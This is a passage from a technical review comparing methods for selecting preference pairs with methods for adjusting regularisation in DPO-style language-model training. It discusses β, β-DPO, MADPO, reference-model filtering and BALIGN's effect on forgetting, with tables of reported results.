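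Qi and colleagues select on the same quantity once, before training, whereas the soft filter adjusts as the model learns. The soft filter does not protect against wrong labels, because mislabelled pairs keep the most weight.

The other β, in front of σ, has the opposite effect early in training, which has led to contradictory descriptions of what β does. *SP²DPO* (2026), which sets β separately for each pair by analysing its content, describes larger values as giving stronger updates and smaller ones as anchoring the model more tightly. Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, describes larger values as more conservative.

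Each description fits part of the process. A pair's initial weight in the gradient is β/2, so it is ten times larger with β = 0.1 than with β = 0.01. The two weights are equal at a margin of about 31, and beyond that the smaller β gives the larger weight. Since a smaller β also sets a more distant target, Rho's description is correct about where training ends up. The early difference matters less in practice because developers usually train with optimisers such as Adam, which largely cancel a constant factor in the gradient.

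### Wide margins and a small β

A model often learns to separate strongly separated pairs quickly, so at a high β the soft filter soon gives them little weight. This reduces the benefit of selecting them. Deng and colleagues argue that a smaller β should therefore let the model learn more from selected data.

When Llama 3 8B Instruct was trained at β = 0.01 on pairs of its own responses, 3,000 pairs chosen by BeeS, which combines explicit and implicit margins, worked about as well as the full set of roughly 60,000. However, 6,000 selected pairs had already beaten the full set at β = 0.1, so it is unclear how much of the reduction in data needed comes from the smaller β.

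The combination can also fail badly. Deng and colleagues' runs that produced garbled text used the pairs with the widest margins and β = 0.01. In the Mistral run, the log-probability of the chosen responses fell from about −400 to −1,400, and that of the rejected ones from −600 to −4,600. The average implicit margin, which is the difference between these two drops, reached about 3,000.

At β = 0.01, a pair's weight falls to 1% of its starting value when its margin reaches about 530. Pairs could hardly have reached a margin of 3,000 through their own gradients. More likely, updates for other pairs kept raising their margins, since all pairs share the model's parameters. The soft filter can nearly eliminate a pair's own gradient, but it does not limit how far the whole model moves. Selection therefore needed an additional constraint here, such as a shorter run.

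### Adapting β to each batch

*β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) found that the best β varies with how informative the pairs are. In Rho's account of the results, pairs with a wide gap do best with a high β, which prevents overfitting, and pairs with a subtle gap need a low one. This seems to contradict Deng and colleagues, who paired wide margins with a low β. But a low β can help a model learn more from a few thousand clear pairs in a short run and still lead it to overfit them in a longer one, as the garbled outputs suggest.

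β-DPO combines an adaptive β with a filter. For each batch of pairs, it sets

$$\beta_{\text{batch}} = \beta_0\,\big(1 + a(\bar m - m_0)\big)$$

where $\beta_0$ is the base value, $\bar m$ is the batch's average implicit margin, $m_0$ is a threshold, and a, between 0 and 1, controls the sensitivity. Suppose $\beta_0$ = 0.1, a = 0.1 and $m_0$ = 5. A batch with an average margin of 20 gets a β of 0.25, which reduces σ(−βm) at that margin from 0.12 to 0.007. The method thus strengthens the filter that DPO already contains.

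The second component draws a smaller batch at random, and the probability of keeping a pair follows a bell curve over its margin, centred on $m_0$. If $m_0$ is 5 and the standard deviation is 10, pairs with margins of 25 and −15 are each kept at about 14% of the rate for a pair at 5. The filter therefore removes both pairs that the model has already learned and pairs that may have wrong labels.

Rho criticises both the batch-averaged β and the filtering. A batch with one pair at 20 and another at −10 averages 5, so both pairs get the base β, although they need different treatment. The formula can also produce a negative β. With the settings above, a batch averaging −10 gets −0.05, and the loss then trains the model to favour the rejected responses. Filtering may also discard pairs that the model could still learn from.

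Another limitation is that every implicit margin is zero at the start of training, so the filter cannot distinguish between pairs and every batch gets the same β. A method that measures margins beforehand can use them from the first step.

### Adapting the loss to each pair

Rho's own method, MADPO, trains a reward model first and uses each pair's explicit margin Δ to set a fixed weight w:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,w(\Delta)\log\sigma(\beta m), \qquad w(\Delta) = \begin{cases} \sigma(c\,\Delta)/\sigma(\Delta) & \text{if } \Delta > -\tau \\ 1 & \text{if } \Delta \le -\tau \end{cases}$$

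The coefficient c is above 1 for close pairs, where the size of the margin, |Δ|, is less than the threshold τ, and below 1 for clear ones. If the data contain enough judgements, the model's βm for a close pair settles at cΔ instead of Δ. A coefficient of 4 therefore has the same effect as dividing β by 4 for that pair alone.

The formula loosens the constraint on close pairs but tightens it very little on clear pairs, although Rho presents it as doing both. For a clear pair, only the weight of the expected label changes, because the reverse label falls below −τ and keeps a weight of 1. The target becomes log σ(cΔ) − log σ(−Δ), which is at most log 2, or 0.69, below Δ. The weight of a clear, correctly labelled pair also never falls below one half, although Rho says that c near zero makes the model ignore such pairs almost entirely.

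The table shows the weights as c falls from 4 to 0, with τ fixed at 7. Rho uses c = 4 and τ = 7 in one test, and the other values of c are for illustration.

| Explicit margin | Weight |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 1.34 |
| −1 | 0.07 |
| −3 | 0.0002 |
| −10 | 1 |

The largest changes affect pairs with slightly negative margins, where the reward model scores the rejected response higher than the preferred one. MADPO gives these pairs almost no weight, so it works mainly as a selection method, even though Rho describes it as adaptive regularisation. Rho restores full weight to the most suspicious pairs, those with margins below −7, because their weights would otherwise become extremely large.

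Rho compared the methods on the Reddit summaries, using Qwen 2.5 7B and about 98,000 pairs. Gemini 3 Flash judged the models' summaries for 1,000 test prompts in both orders, and a model won only if both verdicts favoured it. The figures are net win rates (the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses) over a range of sampling temperatures.

| MADPO against | Net win rate (points) |
|---|---|
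| IPO | 64.8 to 68.0 |
| DPO | 30.9 to 35.0 |
| β-DPO | 2.2 to 11.3 |

The advantage over DPO is large even though Rho tuned β for every method. The smaller advantage over β-DPO is less certain, because sampling 1,000 prompts by itself gives a standard error of up to 3.2 points. β-DPO must also have done much better than DPO here, so the two methods that combine selection with an adaptive constraint beat the two with a fixed constraint.

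Most of the gain came from the weights for close pairs. DPO alone had a net win rate of 42 to 45 points against the untrained model. Adding only the weights for clear pairs raised it to between 48 and 52, while adding only the weights for close pairs raised it to between 80 and 83. Rho concludes that learning aggressively from subtle preferences matters most. But the weights for close pairs also suppress labels that the reward model mildly rejects, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. Running ordinary DPO without the pairs whose labels are mildly rejected would help separate them.

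A stress test flipped the labels on clear pairs amounting to 30% of the data. Gradients stayed about as stable as DPO's with the exception below −τ, but spiked by orders of magnitude without it. The test did not measure the quality of the summaries, and many of the flipped pairs would have had full weight.

Rho acknowledges that one model and one task cannot establish a general advantage. MADPO raises the target for close preferences, whereas Amini and colleagues' offset raises it for strong ones. Both methods beat ordinary DPO in their own tests, so their gains cannot both come from treating strong pairs in the one right way.

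### Selected data under other losses

If a better loss could replace selection, selected data should help less once a developer has changed the loss. Deng and colleagues made two comparisons relevant to this prediction.

DPO trained on BeeS subsets at β = 0.01 improved both the raw and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. SimPO, β-DPO and AlphaDPO, trained on the full dataset, mainly improved the length-controlled rate, and by less. This favours selection over changing the loss, but the two sides differed in data, training length and loss at once. The comparison also leaves out the most interesting case, β-DPO or SimPO trained on the BeeS subset.

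In the other comparison, Deng and colleagues did combine selected data with different losses. They trained Llama 3 8B on 6,000 BeeS pairs with IPO, SLiC and KTO, which learns from single responses labelled desirable or undesirable instead of from pairs. All three losses gave better results with the selected pairs than with the full dataset, and IPO improved by over 12%. With the instruct version of the model, the selected pairs gave better results in most comparisons but not all.

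IPO's large gain from selection is evidence that selection and regularisation can't simply replace each other, because IPO already regularises by setting a finite target for every margin. The target may explain the gain, because it is the same for every pair and suits an obvious preference much better than a near tie. Removing the near ties leaves pairs that fit the target. In that case, selection would be correcting a weakness in the regulariser rather than limiting how far the model moves.

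### Choosing pairs with the reference model

The reference model can also do the selecting. Diwan, Ergen and colleagues (2025), in *Clear Preferences Leave Traces*, compute the average log-probability per token that it gives each response, and keep a pair if

$$\left|\frac{\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}{|y_c|} - \frac{\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}{|y_r|}\right| \ge \delta$$

Because the gap is an absolute value, the reference model does not have to favour the right response. Diwan and colleagues found that UltraFeedback pairs with larger gaps also had larger differences in GPT-4 quality scores. The method needs no reward model or extra training, and it uses log-probabilities that DPO already requires.

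They trained three models at β = 0.01 and scored them on MT-Bench. Each cell after the first column gives the score, then the share of the data that remained.

| Model | Full dataset | δ = 0.5 | δ = 1 | δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 6.96 | 7.13 (70%) | 6.97 (48%) | 6.99 (21%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.40 | – | 7.77 (57%) | 7.80 (31%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.74 | – | 7.88 (57%) | 7.85 (48%) |

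Every selected subset did at least as well as the full dataset, with the largest gains on coding, mathematics and reasoning. But most of the overall gains were small, and Diwan and colleagues did not train on random subsets of the same size. Mistral scored almost the same with 21% of the data as with all of it, which could mean that the method found the useful pairs or that most pairs were unnecessary.

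When developers select data with the same reference model they regularise toward, its errors affect both steps. *Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training* (2025), which selects individual tokens within responses, warns that selection may pick the wrong ones if the reference model is poorly aligned.

### Selecting pairs to limit forgetting

Developers usually rely on the anchor to preserve what a model already knows. Preference training often reduces general abilities such as mathematics or coding, a loss known as the alignment tax. Kim, Lian and colleagues tried to reduce this loss by choosing different preference pairs in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (August 2026).

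Their method, BALIGN, gives each pair three risk scores and keeps the pairs with the lowest weighted total:

- The reference gap is the same difference in average log-probability that Diwan and colleagues use. A large gap in favour of the chosen response means that the model has little to learn, and a large gap against it means that training must overturn a strong existing preference.
- The length difference matters because a longer response can widen the implicit margin without being better. If training raises every token's log-probability by 0.05 in both responses, a chosen response with 200 more tokens gains a margin of 10.
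- The similarity score measures how much vocabulary the pair shares with general tasks. Kim and colleagues expect pairs with a similar vocabulary to interfere with existing knowledge.

To test each score, they divided Anthropic's dialogues into fifths and trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on each fifth. Forgetting is the average drop, in percentage points, on five benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and instruction-following. Gain is the increase in the share of test pairs that the model ranks correctly. Each cell shows forgetting first, then gain.

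| Fifth of the data | Reference gap | Length difference | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 0.08 / 3.33 | 0.38 / 3.20 | 0.95 / 3.80 |
| Second | 0.37 / 3.46 | 0.82 / 2.95 | 1.43 / 3.93 |
| Third | 0.52 / 4.02 | 1.77 / 2.26 | 0.73 / 3.42 |
| Fourth | 0.84 / 3.33 | 1.35 / 3.20 | 0.84 / 2.61 |
| Highest risk | 3.48 / 1.75 | 2.19 / 3.12 | 0.85 / 1.67 |

The fifth of pairs with the largest reference gaps caused over 40 times as much forgetting as the fifth with the smallest. Both groups were the same size, so the amount of training cannot explain the difference. The similarity score predicted how much the model gained from a pair but had no clear relation to forgetting, contrary to its theory, under which interference should have caused forgetting.

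This result conflicts with the advice of Diwan and colleagues, who keep the pairs that BALIGN avoids. Diwan and colleagues started from models that had only had supervised fine-tuning, whereas the instruct model had already gone through preference training, so a large gap may reflect a preference it had already learned. The two studies also measured different things, and MT-Bench is not designed to detect forgetting.

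Kim and colleagues then compared selection methods that each kept 5% of the data. Each cell again gives forgetting, then gain.

| Training pairs | Llama, helpfulness | Llama, harmlessness | Qwen 2.5 7B, helpfulness | Qwen 2.5 7B, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.35 / 3.76 | 5.42 / 8.67 | 2.31 / 3.33 | 1.49 / 8.06 |
| Random 5% | 2.09 / 3.16 | 1.08 / 7.00 | 1.13 / 1.92 | 0.70 / 3.46 |
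| Selective DPO | 5.18 / 5.64 | 5.41 / 10.53 | 2.19 / 3.37 | 3.42 / 8.91 |
| BeeS | 3.54 / 4.36 | 3.00 / 9.37 | 1.24 / 2.86 | 1.13 / 6.52 |
| BALIGN | 0.86 / 4.61 | 0.93 / 10.82 | 0.38 / 3.39 | 0.13 / 8.37 |

BeeS and Selective DPO, which both favour strongly separated pairs, caused more forgetting than random selection in all four settings. With a twentieth of the training, Selective DPO caused about as much forgetting as the full dataset in three settings and more than twice as much in the fourth. Models learn the preference faster from clear, consistent pairs, but they also forget more per update. Developers who adopt this kind of selection may therefore need to regularise more strongly toward the reference model than before.

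BALIGN had the least forgetting in every column while matching or exceeding the full dataset's gain. Selection can therefore provide part of the anchor's effect, if pairs are chosen to limit forgetting rather than for preference strength. The comparison somewhat favours BALIGN, because its similarity score uses examples from the general tasks and Kim and colleagues tuned its settings on held-out data. BeeS and Selective DPO were not designed to preserve general abilities.

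### Fewer pairs also mean less training

Training on a smaller dataset for the same number of passes involves fewer updates, so the model has less opportunity to drift from the reference model, whichever pairs remain. Better results from a small subset could therefore come from the shorter run.

This effect was large on the Reddit summaries, where Deng and colleagues got 46.50% with 2,000 random pairs and 36.75% with the full dataset. Even 2,000 pairs with margins near zero, which should be poor training data, beat the full dataset, with 42.00% when selected by explicit margin and 43.00% by implicit margin. These runs used β = 0.5, five times the value for the other tasks, so a fairly strong anchor did not prevent the harm from a long run.

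On Anthropic's dialogues, training on random pairs did nearly 8 points worse than training on the full dataset, so either the shorter run stopped too early or the model needed more varied examples. On UltraFeedback, the two results were close. Comparing a selected subset with the full dataset can therefore make selection look helpful on one task and harmful on another, even if the selection itself has no effect.

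Training on 2,000 random pairs for two passes processes 4,000 pairs. A developer could do nearly the same by stopping the run on the full summaries dataset about 4% of the way through its first pass. Saving a copy of the model at that point takes almost no effort, so any selection method should have to produce a better model than that copy.

Kim and colleagues' table allows a similar calculation for forgetting. Their full helpfulness run made about 1,030 updates, and each run on 5% of the data made about 50. For Llama, random selection removed 61% of the forgetting and only 16% of the gain, so most of the small subset's protection in this case came from training less. BALIGN reduced forgetting further, from 2.09 to 0.86 points, and this further reduction is the part that can be attributed to selection.

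A random subset of the same size is the right control for a selected subset, but it only shows whether the selected pairs are better for a run of that length. The full dataset might be best at some intermediate length, and the selected subset might do worse if training continued. Increasing the number of passes over the subset until every run has the same number of updates does not solve this, because a model that sees 2,000 pairs dozens of times will start to memorise them.

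### Varying both at once

The most direct test of replacement would vary both β and the share of pairs kept in a single grid. If stronger regularisation could replace selection, training on the full dataset would match training on the selected subset, each at its best β. If each method did something the other could not, some combination would beat the best result from either alone. No published study appears to report the full grid, though several cover parts of it.

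*On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) selects the prompts on which preferences between responses vary most. It compares these with randomly selected prompts and the lowest-variance prompts, and repeats the comparison at β = 0.01. The highest-variance prompts still gave the best results for every model and dataset, so their advantage did not depend on a single β. The test does not show whether random selection could match them with a different β.

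Diwan and colleagues tried β = 0.1 as well as 0.01 with their subsets. The stronger constraint raised Llama 3.1's MT-Bench score by about 0.1 and left Llama 3's unchanged or about 0.1 lower. They conclude that 0.01 works well at any threshold. But they describe these results only briefly, and differences this small could easily be noise.

Other sweeps fix the selection and vary only β. In *Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training*, which selects tokens, a model with half a billion parameters did best at β = 0.01 and worse at 0.001, 0.05 and 0.1, so the constraint still needed tuning.

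Poorly selected pairs may call for much stronger regularisation, meaning a higher β. In *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026), a model judged its own answers to create preference pairs and often could not tell good answers from bad. At β = 0.1, the trained model solved 5.06% of problems on its first attempt. The best configuration used β = 5 and solved 13.56%, still less than SFT. A high β limits what the model learns from bad pairs but does not correct them. Some of the improvement may also come from the model staying closer to its starting point.

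Kim and colleagues came closest to running a full grid. They varied β from 0.01 to 0.5 for BALIGN and competing selection methods while keeping the subset at 5%. Lowering β generally improved the ranking of preferences but increased forgetting, and raising it did the reverse. BALIGN balanced the two better than the other methods across the whole range. If β could replace the choice of pairs, at least one of the five values tested should have let another method match BALIGN, but none did. Because the subset size never changed, the sweep does not show how the best β shifts as a developer discards more data.
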